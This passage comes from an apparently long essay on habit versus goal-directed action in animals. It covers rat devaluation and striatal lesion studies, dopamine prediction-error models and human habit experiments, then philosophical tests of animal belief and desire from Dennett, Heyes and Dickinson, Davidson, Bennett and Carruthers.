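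Adams's comparison also does not show which feature of the longer training mattered, since the rats with 500 rewarded presses had eaten five times as many pellets. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* separates the effects of pressing and eating, using hunger instead of illness. Rats that had learned to press while hungry pressed less when they were no longer hungry, but only if they had eaten the pellets while not hungry between training and test. After longer training, eating the pellets beforehand made no difference. A second experiment showed that this depended on how much experience the rats had of the pellets while hungry, not on the extra pressing. If the same is true of illness, it is a problem for any theory in which repeating an action makes it a habit.

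### Damaging one system and sparing the other

If the rat has two mechanisms, an experimenter should be able to damage one and leave the other working. Most relevant studies concern the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that receives dopamine from cells in the midbrain. Its upper part has an outer region, the dorsolateral striatum, and an inner region, the dorsomedial striatum.

Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, trained rats to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules like those Herrnstein used with pigeons. Earlier work had shown that such schedules tend to produce habits. Some rats had damage to the dorsolateral striatum, and others had sham surgery, which leaves it intact. The experimenters then gave some rats in each group lithium chloride to make them dislike sucrose and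 gave the rest harmless saline. In the extinction test, the sham-operated rats pressed whether or not they still liked sucrose, while the rats with dorsolateral damage pressed less if they had come to dislike it.

To check whether the damage had made the aversion stronger, Yin and colleagues measured how much sucrose the rats would consume. The treatment reduced consumption by a similar amount in both groups. A second experiment added rats with dorsomedial damage, which did not press the lever less after the treatment, so the effect did not come from damage to the striatum in general.

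In 2005, Yin, Sean Ostlund, Knowlton and Balleine reported the opposite effect from damage to the rear part of the dorsomedial striatum. The training they used normally leaves rats sensitive to devaluation, but rats with this damage pressed as though the devalued food were still good. Temporarily silencing the same region with a drug had a similar effect. Daw and colleagues list several other areas where damage removes sensitivity to devaluation even after moderate training, including the prelimbic cortex (part of the rat's prefrontal cortex) and the basolateral amygdala.

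The two striatal results are more convincing together than separately, because damage that merely made rats clumsy or forgetful might remove a difference between groups but would be unlikely to create one where healthy rats show none. Dopamine is also involved. Faure, Haberland and colleagues (2005), in *Lesion to the Nigrostriatal Dopamine System Disrupts Stimulus-Response Habit Formation*, destroyed part of the dopamine supply to the striatum, and the rats' pressing stayed sensitive to devaluation despite long training.

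Overtrained rats also seem to keep the information they need for planning. Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross found in 2003 that temporarily inactivating another part of the prefrontal cortex, the infralimbic cortex, made overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again. Rats whose pressing had become a habit also regained their sensitivity without surgery, after one training session in which a different kind of pellet unexpectedly replaced the usual one. In both cases the rats could have adjusted their pressing only if they still had a record of which food it used to earn. So an architectural description can assign a single rat two values for pressing at the same time, −0.5 in one system and 0.5 in another.

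These experiments identify the tissue a habit requires, but they don't show what that tissue stores. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum would have the same effect on pressing whether the region stored values or only an association between the lever and pressing it.

### Which system controls the press

Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain uses whichever system is less uncertain about the value of an action. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true value, not risk. If a rat knew that exactly half of its presses were rewarded, each press would still be risky, but the rat would have no uncertainty about the value of pressing.

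In their model, each system holds a probability distribution over the possible values of an action. The mean is the system's estimate and the variance is its uncertainty. The estimate with the lower variance determines the choice, whether or not it is the higher estimate. Suppose that, after the illness, the planning system's estimate for pressing is −0.5 with a variance of 0.02, and the cached estimate is 0.5 with a variance of 0.01. The rat then presses, because the cached estimate is more precise. If the variances were reversed, it would mostly refrain.

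Early in training, the planning system's estimates are more precise because it uses data efficiently. A single discovery about the tray immediately changes the value of every action that leads there, whereas cached values improve more slowly, through bootstrapping. But planning requires computation, and Daw and colleagues assume that every step of it adds some error. Reading out a stored value avoids this error. After enough training, the cached value of the lever press becomes the more precise estimate, and pressing stops responding to devaluation.

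The model makes different predictions for entering the food tray and for tasks with two actions. Entering the tray is one step from the food and pressing is two, so planning accumulates less error for the tray, and tray entries should remain sensitive to devaluation. When a rat has two actions that earn two different foods, it gets less experience with each. This shortage of data reduces the slower learner's accuracy more, so planning should keep controlling pressing even after long training. Daw and colleagues obtained all of these patterns in simulations of up to 100 rewarded trials, averaged over 250 runs (1,000 for the task with two actions).

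The patterns match earlier findings in rats, but only qualitatively, which is how Daw and colleagues present the match. The result depends heavily on the assumed error in planning. Without it, the planning system in their model would have no disadvantage, and long training would not cause it to lose control. The evidence about tray entries is also weaker than the evidence about pressing. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues illustrate, the effect was significant only when the healthy rats were pooled with two groups of brain-damaged ones.

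A more demanding test concerns rats that, after a single illness, press less only if they have tasted the food again. The usual explanation is that the planning system learns from this taste that the food has become unpleasant. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that the planning system has already learned this, and that the taste makes it more certain, which lets it take control from the cached value. If they are right, rats with a damaged caching system shouldn't need the extra taste, whereas on the usual explanation they would need it as much as any other rat.

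### When long training fails to produce a habit

The effect of long training is less dependable than the standard account suggests. Ruth Colwill and Rescorla reported in 1985 that rats' responding was still sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. Their task had two actions and two outcomes, so Daw and colleagues could treat it as a special case. But *Duration-specific effects of outcome devaluation in temporal control* reports habits in a task that also had two levers and two foods. Rats had to press one lever after a two-second signal and the other after an eight-second signal. One lever earned grain and the other earned sucrose. With overtraining, the rats' responses became insensitive to devaluation. Perhaps the signals matter, because each one leaves the rat with only one correct lever. Either way, the number of actions and outcomes isn't enough to predict whether a habit will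 form.

The timing of the food may matter as well as the amount of training. In 2019, Gonzalo Urcelay and Sietse Jonkman rewarded every press but varied how long the food took to arrive. Rats were goal-directed when the food came immediately but not when it came 20 seconds later. A delay makes it harder to learn which action produced the food, so the delayed group's insensitivity to devaluation could reflect poor planning as easily as a strong habit. In any devaluation test, an animal that keeps working for a food it no longer wants might have a strong habit or be unable to use what it has learned about the outcome.

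The effect has been difficult to obtain in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported it in volunteers who pressed keys for two snacks and then ate their fill of one. The 15 people who had trained for three days were less sensitive to the change in that snack's value than the 16 who had trained for one. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments that failed to find an effect of long training, including two attempts to replicate the 2009 result.

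In one of their experiments, 74 students learned to avoid mild electric shocks to either wrist by pressing a pedal on the same side when a warning appeared. One group of 36 had six training trials, and another group of 38 had 99 trials. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. The second group pressed the now pointless pedal no more often than the first, although it should have pressed more often if longer training had created a habit.

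The failure is informative because the experiments had at least 24 people per group, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect about half the size of the original. But 99 trials in one session is little practice compared with 500 rewarded presses, let alone with most human habits, and people who have just watched someone unplug a wire have an unusually clear reason to stop. So the experiments show only that these procedures don't reliably produce habits in people. People with compulsive disorders often do poorly in devaluation tests. De Wit and colleagues conclude that if more training doesn't make healthy people fail these tests, the patients' failures may come from weak goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits.

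More recent studies have had some success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a game-like phone app in which longer training did reduce sensitivity to devaluation. The people who engaged most with the app were more likely to remain goal-directed, although they had more practice and earned more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responding after a single session of about an hour. That method required excluding roughly half of the participants in one version and 30% in another. Nobody has yet shown that it measures the same thing as other habit tasks do, or that it measures the habits people have in daily life.

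### What dopamine signals teach

The strongest biological support for cached values comes from dopamine. In the update rule for the cached value, the term r − Q(press) is a reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward predicted. With a cached value of 0.5, a pellet produces an error of +0.5 and an empty tray produces −0.5. Wolfram Schultz, Dayan and Read Montague argued in 1997 that the firing of many dopamine cells tracks this error. The cells fire more when a reward is better than predicted and less when an expected reward does not arrive, and during learning their response moves from the reward to the cue that predicts it. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes the usual interpretation, that the signal transfers a quantity of value from the reward to the cue.

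If dopamine teaches only values, and habits depend on dopamine, then habits would seem to consist of cached values. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig rejected this in *Habits without Values* (2019). They proposed that a habit is a record of what the animal has tended to do in a situation, whether or not it paid. The strength of the habit of pressing, H, would change by

H(press) ← H(press) + α[c − H(press)],

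where c is 1 if the rat presses and 0 if it does something else. The food doesn't appear in the rule. A goal-directed system starts the rat pressing because it wants food, and each press then makes the next one more likely.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's proposal and the cached value both predict that a well-trained rat will keep pressing in the extinction test. Their predictions differ once pressing produces disgusting pellets. With α = 0.1, after one press that delivers such a pellet, a cached value of 0.5 falls to 0.35, but a habit strength of 0.9 rises to 0.91 because the rat has pressed again. A habit without values can weaken only if something else, such as the goal-directed system, stops the rat from pressing.

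If such a habit system exists, it needs its own teaching signal, an action prediction error. This is c − H(press), the difference between what the animal did and how strongly the system predicted it. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports such a signal in mice. A mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a mixture of tones, and then chose between two side ports. It earned a reward for choosing one port if the tones were mostly low and the other if they were mostly high. The experimenters measured dopamine in the ventral striatum, where they expected reward prediction errors, and in the tail of the striatum, at its rear end.

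Dopamine in the ventral striatum followed reward, but dopamine in the tail of the striatum hardly responded to reward and rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. This movement signal shrank as the mice learned the task, even after Greenstreet and colleagues controlled for changes in speed and turning angle. It was smaller when a mouse repeated the choice it had made the last time it heard the same sound. It grew again when unfamiliar white noise replaced one of the sounds, although the movement was familiar. An action prediction error should behave this way, because it depends on how predictable the movement is in that situation.

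To test whether mice learn from the signal, the experimenters used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum while the mice were choosing. Over a session, the mice became biased towards the choice that had accompanied the stimulation. The stimulation had no immediate effect on the choice under way, so it did not just push the animal to one side. Triggering dopamine release in the same region when the outcome arrived did not produce this bias.

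Greenstreet and colleagues also built a model with a value-based system and a value-free one. The value-free system can't learn the task alone, because it reinforces whatever the mouse chooses, and at first the mouse chooses at random. Once the value-based system has begun to favour the correct port, the value-free system reinforces that choice and speeds up learning. This fits the finding that mice with damage to the tail of the striatum learned more slowly than controls and never became as accurate. Silencing the tail's output cells made no significant difference early in training, but its effect on choices grew steadily once the mice were getting more than about 65% of trials right. In the model, control passes to the value-free system without the separate arbiter that Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's model requires, because the value-based system's influence on action fades once rewards are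 no longer surprising.

The stimulation results are good evidence for a teaching signal that doesn't depend on reward. The evidence that dopamine in the tail doesn't respond to reward is a little weaker, because Greenstreet and colleagues left out eight mice whose recordings showed a response to reward. They reasoned that the recording fibres had missed the tail, and imaged six of the eight brains to confirm it. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats such as loud sounds or puffs of air. Greenstreet and colleagues saw this too and suggest that separate groups of dopamine cells may carry the two signals.

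The results from these mice may not extend to the rat that keeps pressing for food it won't eat. Yin and colleagues damaged a region other than the tail, and Greenstreet and colleagues recorded dopamine responses to reward in the dorsolateral striatum just in front of the tail. They propose that action prediction errors train habits more widely, partly because movement-related dopamine signals are common in the dorsolateral striatum, but they leave the errors' contribution to habits for future work. The most direct test would be to train rats to press a lever until devaluation no longer affected their pressing, and then see whether the dorsolateral signal followed the food or the press. An exploratory analysis in the phone app study offers some indirect support for the idea that habits don't depend on cached values. People who relied more on model-free learning, which uses such values, tended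 to be goal-directed rather than habitual.

*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) also challenges the standard account. The study recorded dopamine in rats during sensory preconditioning, in which an animal learns that one neutral cue comes before another, then that the second cue comes before food, and finally encounters the first cue again. Dopamine release in both the dorsomedial striatum and the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as errors in predicting reward. There was no reward to predict when the rats met the neutral cues, so an error about value alone couldn't have produced the signal.

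Ventral striatal dopamine looked like a reward prediction error in Greenstreet and colleagues' mice, but in their task no neutral cue predicted another, so it couldn't have revealed the signal about neutral events that Costa and colleagues found. Such a signal would suit a planning system, which has to learn what follows what before it can use that knowledge, much as Tolman's rats learned a maze before there was any food in it. In 2005, Daw and colleagues described the role of dopamine in planning as wholly unresolved. Costa and colleagues' recordings suggest that dopamine could also help the planning system learn, but they are correlational and don't establish that the rats needed the signal to learn how the cues were connected.

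## Describing the animal by beliefs and desires

The claim that a rat has a planning system seems to mean the same as the claim that it presses a lever because of what it believes and wants. Whether it does depends on what makes a state a belief or a desire.

Beliefs and desires are about things, which need not exist. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, traces this point to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who thought that being about something distinguishes the mental from everything else. A person can want to ride a unicorn even though there are none to ride. Similarly, a control rat in the extinction test still presses the lever for pellets, although the lever produces none.

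A belief can also be false. The control rat's belief that pressing brings food was true throughout training but is false during the extinction test, when the lever no longer does anything. This false belief, rather than the present facts about the lever, explains why the rat presses.

When we report a belief, we can't freely swap one description of a thing for another. Suppose the sugar pellets are also the cheapest pellets in the supplier's catalogue. A rat can believe that pressing brings sugar pellets without believing that it brings the cheapest pellets in the catalogue. Chisholm hoped to use this failure of substitution as a logical test for sentences about the mind, but Allen explains, using an example of Quine's, that substitution also fails in some sentences that don't mention minds. Eight is necessarily greater than seven, and eight is the number of planets. But the number of planets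 is not necessarily greater than seven, because there could have been fewer planets.

Beliefs and desires explain behaviour only in combination, which makes it easy to make up explanations. Bennett describes a "libertine procedure" that invents a new belief and desire for each thing an animal does. An animal that climbed a tree might have wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire at the top, or wanted food and thought the top was edible. Such explanations predict nothing because they can be made to fit any behaviour. In the same way, someone could say that the rat with an aversion to sugar still wants sugar but has come to believe that the lever is broken.

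Bennett's remedy is to restrict which beliefs and desires an explanation can attribute to an animal. The beliefs must depend in some regular way on what the animal can sense, and the desires must stay the same unless something observable, such as a large meal, changes them. The story about the broken lever meets neither condition. The rat had no contact with the lever between training and test, so nothing it sensed could have changed its belief about the lever, and it refuses sugar even when it doesn't have to press the lever to get it.

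### Predicting what a rational rat would do

Dennett's intentional stance is a procedure for making predictions from beliefs and desires. For a rat in the experimental group, it has four steps:

1. Treat the rat as a rational agent.
2. Assign it the beliefs it ought to have, given what it has been able to perceive. Pressing earned it sugar throughout training, so it ought to believe that pressing brings sugar.
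3. Assign it the desires it ought to have, given its needs and its condition. It is hungry, so it ought to want food, but sugar has made it ill, so it ought not to want sugar.
4. Predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if its beliefs were true. It should press less than a rat that still wants sugar.

None of these steps involves looking inside the rat. (Philosophers disagree about whether the beliefs assigned in this way are real, but the procedure can be useful either way.)

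Bennett interprets Dennett's advice to people who study animals as a way to test a claim about an animal's mind. We find a situation in which the supposed belief and desire would lead a rational animal to do a certain thing, and see whether the animal does it. If it does, we ask whether a hypothesis that attributes less to the animal would explain the behaviour equally well. If so, we reject the original claim.

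In 1990 Bennett accepted the preference for simpler hypotheses that psychologists call Morgan's canon, but a year later decided that it was only advice about what to expect. It was good advice only because most minds on this planet happen to be fairly simple. When two hypotheses predict different behaviour, we should choose between them by observing which behaviour occurs. When they predict the same behaviour, ordinary scientific caution about needless complexity is enough.

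The word "ought" in the second and third steps is a weak point. What a rat ought to want after an illness depends on how illness affects its wants, which has to be tested by experiment even though the answer seems obvious. Heyes complained in 1987 that Dennett gave scientists too few experiments to do. Allen thinks this may be too harsh, since Dennett had suggested some, but agrees that philosophical work on the subject is most useful when it leads to experiments.

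### A test for belief and a test for desire

Heyes soon proposed tests of her own with Dickinson, one of the two experimenters from 1981. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) restates their 1990 condition that an animal's action deserves an intentional explanation only if experiments show that it results from the rational interaction of an instrumental belief and a desire. The belief has the form "R causes access to O", where R is the action and O is the outcome.

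An animal has to meet two criteria to be described by beliefs and desires. The belief criterion is that the animal acts because it has learned that the action causes an outcome, so its behaviour should change if the action stops causing that outcome. The desire criterion is that the animal acts because it wants the outcome, so its behaviour should change if the outcome loses its value.

Outcome devaluation tests for desire, and the rats in the 1981 experiment passed. Their result was also some evidence of an instrumental belief, because it depended on which food pressing had earned. A more direct test for belief is to change whether pressing makes food more likely. Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of a pellet in any second in which it presses and no chance otherwise. If the experimenter then adds free pellets, so that the chance is also 5% in every second without a press, each press is followed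 by food as often as before. A simple law of effect therefore does not predict that the rat will press less. But pressing no longer makes food more likely, so a rat that has learned this has no reason to press.

Dickinson and Charnock found in 1985 that rats press a lever less as the causal connection between pressing and food weakens. Free food might also reduce pressing by filling the rat up or drawing it to the tray. A related finding makes fullness an unlikely explanation. If a sound accompanies each free pellet, rats keep pressing as though the lever still worked, although they get just as much food. The sound may also save them fruitless trips to the tray, so this finding doesn't rule out every alternative. People who press a key to make a figure appear on a screen have the same illusion, and still think the key works if a signal marks the figures that appear without a press.

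### The food bowl that runs away

A chick running towards its food looks at least as purposeful as a rat pressing a lever. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested whether chicks could learn to reach food by running away from it. Hershberger built an alley that worked like the looking-glass world in Lewis Carroll's story, where Alice can reach things only by walking away from them.

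The subjects were 40 hungry cockerel chicks, four days old when training began. Each chick ate from a stationary food cup in the alley in 20 training trials, and in 5 more the next day. After that, photocells tracked the chick and a motor moved the cup in the same direction. The cup moved twice as far as the chick for 20 of the chicks, and half as far for the other 20. For half the chicks in each group only the cup moved, and for the rest the whole visible surroundings moved with it.

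Suppose the cup starts at distance d and the chick walks a distance x towards it. If the cup moves twice as far, the gap becomes

d + 2x − x = d + x,

so every step forward makes the gap wider. If the chick walks away instead, the cup follows at twice the distance and the gap shrinks to d − x. From the nearest starting point, 7.6 cm from the cup, the chick could have reached the food by retreating 7.6 cm. If the cup moves half as far, the gap is d − x/2, so an ordinary approach works but takes twice as much walking.

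Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with up to a minute to reach the cup. The two groups whose cup moved half as far succeeded on 94% and 99% of trials. The two groups whose cup moved twice as far succeeded on 22% and 35%, and they kept chasing the cup away. The experimenter then switched off the motor and gave every chick ten trials with a stationary cup 53.3 cm away. All four groups reached it on at least 96% of trials, so the earlier failures were not due to chicks being too weak to walk to the food or uninterested in it.

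Hershberger concluded that approach is an automatic process that keeps reducing the visible distance to a target, and that it runs out of control when moving forward increases that distance. Heyes and Dickinson hold that the chicks fail the belief criterion because they kept approaching the food even though this never got them to it.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the ethologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks did get food around 30% of the time, which was perhaps enough to maintain the belief that approaching food brings access to it. The geometry of the alley makes this unlikely. A chick could reach the cup only by moving away from it overall, so its successes were evidence that retreating brings food. But the chicks may have formed a firm belief about approaching food while in their home cages, and a hundred trials may not have changed it.

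Heyes and Dickinson answered with the example of a pigeon which had learned that a small visual stimulus always came before food. The bird pecked at the stimulus, although pecking had no effect on whether food came. The experimenters then introduced an omission schedule, under which food came only on trials when the bird did not peck.

At first the pigeon pecked on every trial and got no food. Food no longer followed the stimulus, so the pecking died away. Then food followed the stimulus again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson report that it often continues indefinitely.

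We might expect the pigeon to keep pecking steadily if it were merely slow to learn that pecking cancels the food, and it should have stopped for good if it had learned this and wanted the food. Instead, it resumed pecking after trials in which it had got food by not pecking, which is harder to explain by a belief that pecking brings food. The Rescorla-Wagner rule easily explains the reversal, because the associative strength of the stimulus falls while pecking cancels the food and rises again when the pigeon gets food by not pecking.

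These are the records of a single bird, but other experiments suggest that pecking of this kind doesn't depend on an instrumental belief. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks from hatching, so the chicks had never approached or pecked at food and had no chance to learn that doing so is a way to get it. They still approached a lighted key and made feeding movements at it when the light had come before food, but not when it had come before sand.

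### Thirst and the taste of sugar

Rats' desires depend on what they have tasted and what state they were in when they tasted it. Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever for either sucrose solution or dry food pellets, made them thirsty instead of hungry, and then tested them in extinction. A thirsty animal has more use for a sweet liquid than for dry pellets, so the rats trained with sucrose should press more. They did, but only if they had previously consumed both the sucrose and the pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, the type of reward used in training made no difference.

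Thirst doesn't make a rat want sucrose solution until the rat has found out what sucrose is like when it is thirsty. Psychologists call this incentive learning. Without knowing about it, someone using the intentional stance would wrongly predict that a thirsty rat will press, because it ought to want the solution and believe that pressing brings it. Incentive learning also explains why the less hungry rats in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* had to eat the pellets in that state before they pressed less.

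The taste requirement can be tested, though one might suspect defenders of an intentional description of adding it just to save that description. If the requirement is correct, two groups of equally thirsty rats with the same training will behave differently when only one group has tasted the rewards while thirsty, and the experiment could have found no difference.

A rat can also behave as though it both wants a food and doesn't. In 1992 Balleine trained rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food when they were not hungry, then tested them when they were hungry, with no food delivered. Hunger made them enter the food tray more often, but it made them press the lever more often only if they had already eaten the food while hungry. When he trained other rats hungry and tested them after they had eaten, they entered the tray less often but pressed just as much. The hungry rats that had never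 eaten the food while hungry therefore seemed to want it if we judge by their visits to the tray, but not if we judge by their lever presses.

Butterfill takes results like these to show that rats have two kinds of motivation. Primary motivational states, such as hunger, thirst and disgust, act directly on responses that a stimulus triggers. Preferences are learned and guide actions that depend on an expected outcome. On this account, "the rat wants the food" could refer to either kind, and the desire criterion concerns only preferences. Butterfill also argues that some actions, such as entering the tray, involve no intention. Someone who thinks every action involves an intention can reply that entering the tray is closer to a reflex. The experiments don't settle what we should call it, but they show that a single attribution of desire can't predict both things the rat does.

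### Can a test show that an animal has no beliefs?

Allen and Bekoff also objected to the whole method of testing for beliefs and desires. They argued that an experiment can't test a hypothesis in isolation, because we can always blame a failed prediction on some other assumption. If a rat keeps pressing after we devalue the sugar, it may have no belief about sugar, or it may have the belief and still like sugar more than we suppose.

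Heyes and Dickinson accepted the general point and said they had never thought otherwise. They used the thirst experiment to show how a tester can go wrong. An experimenter who made rats thirsty and saw no change in pressing might conclude that the pressing wasn't intentional, when the real reason was that the rats hadn't tasted the sucrose while thirsty. But they thought a tester could also be too cautious. People readily talk about beliefs and desires even in sunflowers that turn to the light, so anyone who thinks that beliefs are real states of animals should be able to say what evidence would make them withdraw an attribution.

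This demand is fair, and devaluation and omission experiments partly meet it. Passing both tests is strong evidence that a rat's pressing depends on what it has learned about pressing and on how much it values the food. A failure has more possible explanations, so it is weaker evidence until experimenters have ruled some of them out.

The other general objection was that the tests take too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Bekoff defines his field, cognitive ethology, as the comparative, evolutionary and ecological study of animal minds. From this point of view, an alley where food moves away from the chick is a poor test of a chick's intelligence, because no chick's ancestors ever faced one.

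Heyes and Dickinson replied that it is useful for precisely this reason. Evolution can make behaviour suit an animal's usual surroundings even if the animal does not reason. In a farmyard, a chick that approaches food will do well whether it believes that approaching brings food or approaches automatically. Its behaviour would differ between the two cases only in an unusual environment, where approaching has the wrong effect.

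Allen and Bekoff are right that one failure in a strange environment is weak evidence that an animal lacks beliefs. A person wearing goggles that swap left and right will at first reach the wrong way for a cup, but nobody concludes that they have no beliefs about where it is. However, people adapt to such goggles with practice, whereas the chicks still failed in most trials over ten days. This strengthens the evidence against an instrumental belief, at least for this one kind of behaviour in very young birds.

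Allen and Bekoff also denied that beliefs must affect behaviour through reasoning about means and ends. A bee may have a map of its surroundings, or a predator a mental image of its prey, and that state might be about something even if the response it causes fails the tests for belief and desire. Heyes and Dickinson conceded that this could happen, but objected that if an animal's response bears no rational relation to what a state is supposedly about, the response gives us no way to tell that the state is about anything.

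Allen's later work suggests a less strict way of using the criteria. Before chemists understood atoms, they identified gold by its colour, density and hardness. If they had treated those properties as the definition of gold, they would have prejudged what gold was and learned less from comparing samples. Allen thinks scientists should likewise treat theories of intentionality as initial ways of sorting cases, which later evidence can revise. On that view, researchers can use the tests for belief and desire to show that lever pressing and the pigeon's pecking are different kinds of behaviour, but some states that fail the tests might still be beliefs.

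### Davidson and the need for language

Davidson would have denied that even a rat that passed both tests has beliefs. According to Allen, Davidson argued in 1975 that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and can have that concept only if it can interpret speech. Rats can't interpret speech, so on this view they have no beliefs.

Davidson thought that a creature must have the concept of belief to have beliefs, because believing something means taking it to be true, and this requires some grasp of the difference between how things seem and how they are. He illustrated this with surprise. If I think there is a coin in my pocket and find none, I am surprised because I realise my belief was wrong. A rat that finds the food tray empty may also react and change what it does next, but Davidson would say that this is not surprise, because the rat need not have any thought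 about its earlier belief.

Davidson had a separate argument, based on what beliefs are about. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, illustrate it with a dog barking up a tree that a squirrel has climbed. Davidson held that the dog couldn't believe the squirrel is in the tree without having many other beliefs, about what squirrels are, what trees are and what it is for one thing to be in another. Most of these would have to be true, or the dog's belief wouldn't be about squirrels. We don't credit dogs with so many beliefs, so on this argument we shouldn't credit them with any.

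The philosopher Stephen Stich drew a more cautious conclusion from similar premises. He thought that animals might have beliefs, but that we could never say what they believe, because an animal's other beliefs differ too much from ours for our words to express what it believes.

Explaining why the rat presses the lever seems to require less than either argument demands. Carruthers replies to the argument about content that we can describe a belief from the outside, without supposing that the animal thinks of things as we do. We can say that the rat expects pressing to bring the pellets that the lever used to deliver, and leave open whether it thinks of them as sugar. Allen similarly suggests that carefully comparing what dogs and people can tell apart would let us describe a dog's belief in our own words, though at some length. Starzak and Newen add that an animal's behaviour over many situations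 can show that it has beliefs even if we can't say exactly what they are.

The argument from error is harder to answer, because the answer depends on what having a belief involves. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley accepts that an agent's reasons must allow for mistakes and form part of a wider pattern. But she argues that an animal can meet these requirements in a limited range of situations, even if it can't use what it knows for every purpose. The lever-pressing rat fits this description, because it can be wrong about what the lever does and it adjusts when the connection between pressing and food changes. Davidson could reply that an animal can make and correct mistakes without understanding that it has made them. That is true, but it doesn't show that having a belief requires such understanding.

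Davidson's condition has little to do with mechanism. Even a complete description of the connections in the rat's brain would not change his verdict, unless the rat turned out to have a language.

### Bennett and what the situations share

Bennett's condition is that we should attribute to an animal the belief that P only when we can't pick out the situations in which it behaves a certain way without mentioning P, or in some simpler way. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus covers every case, so we have no reason to mention a belief about food. But suppose an animal behaves a certain way in many situations that have no sight, sound or smell in common. If all they share is that each gives the animal evidence that it can get food, we may attribute a belief about food.

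He gives the example of an animal that makes an alarm call whenever it sees a dark patch against a clear sky. The animal may believe that a predator is near, or the patch may simply trigger the call. To find out, we vary the circumstances. If the animal also calls in response to a particular smell, a rustle in the grass and dozens of other things, the list of separate triggers grows. We should check whether one subtle stimulus, such as a high-pitched sound, was present every time. If none was, and each situation gave the animal evidence of a predator, "it believes that a predator is near" becomes the best single description.

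Since the animal can make mistakes, the situations need only be relevantly similar, given what it can perceive, to situations that contain predators. After a criticism by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, Bennett accepted that a call that always sounds the same can express a belief, provided that the situations that prompt it are varied enough.

The case for attributing a belief to the trained rat is weaker under this rule than under Heyes and Dickinson's criteria. The rat presses one lever in one chamber, so the sight of the lever is enough to identify when it presses. The two groups in the extinction test have the same lever in front of them, so what they sense at the time can't explain the difference between them. Bennett can explain it as a difference in desire, since he allows that desires can change through observable causes, and illness after eating is one. But to attribute the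 belief as well, he would want to see the rat press in situations that had little in common except evidence that pressing brings sugar.

Such variety isn't enough on its own. Imagine a rat that has had long training with 30 signals, including tones, lights and smells, which share no sensory feature but are each evidence that pressing will bring sugar. The rat's pressing might still have become a habit that continues even when sugar makes it ill. The rat would then have 30 separate triggers for pressing and wouldn't need a belief about sugar. Bennett could reply that beliefs and desires must together fit what the rat does, and that they don't fit if it keeps pressing for sugar it no longer wants. But we would discover this only by devaluing the sugar, so his rule has to be combined with a test for desire.

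Bennett's condition doesn't require a particular mechanism either, only one that makes the animal sensitive to many kinds of evidence. He suspects that the causes of behaviour are always in the brain, and that explanations by belief and desire group together actions that have no common neural cause, rather than identifying what causes them.

### Carruthers and the architecture of belief

For Carruthers, having a mind means having a certain cognitive architecture. Perception has to feed belief states, which have to interact with separate desire states to select an action. Each state must be distinct from the others and have parts that correspond to what it is about, and its effects must depend on those parts. It isn't enough that we can usefully describe an animal as if it had beliefs and desires.

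Carruthers argues that honeybees meet this condition. A bee that has learned that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive flies 200 metres north if it is at the hive and wants nectar, and 200 metres south if it is at the nectar and wants to go home. One stored fact produces opposite flights, depending on the bee's goal and location. A separate mechanism for each kind of trip could produce the same behaviour, but he thinks this unlikely, because bees would need at least five such mechanisms, each repeating the same demanding calculations of distance and direction.

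The bee doesn't need to represent its own flying as a cause of getting nectar. Carruthers therefore rejects the requirement that every belief-guided action involve an instrumental belief about causes, since beliefs about where things are can guide action too. This also lets him answer Heyes and Dickinson's question about the bee's map, because the bee's behaviour is rational in relation to what the map is supposed to represent. A direct test would make his answer stronger, since the argument against separate mechanisms rests mainly on economy.

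A planning system has much of what Carruthers asks for, because it represents what pressing produces separately from what a pellet is worth. It could also combine the value of a pellet with a different connection, such as the one between pulling a chain and getting the same pellets. A rat that relied only on a cached value for pressing would press without a belief about pellets or a desire for them.

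Starzak and Newen object that Carruthers draws the line too sharply. They agree that a belief is an informational state that isn't tied to one response and can combine with various desires, but they think this independence from a particular response comes in degrees and probably evolved gradually. In some ants, the smell of oleic acid triggers only one behaviour, carrying dead nestmates away. The piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest. It can learn which people are dangerous, but it has only this one response to a threat near the nest. The rat's information about the lever is less tightly tied to its behaviour than the ant's or the plover's, since illness, hunger or thirst can change what the rat does with it. But it guides far fewer kinds of behaviour than a person's belief that it is raining, which might lead them to take an umbrella,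 water the garden less or stay at home.

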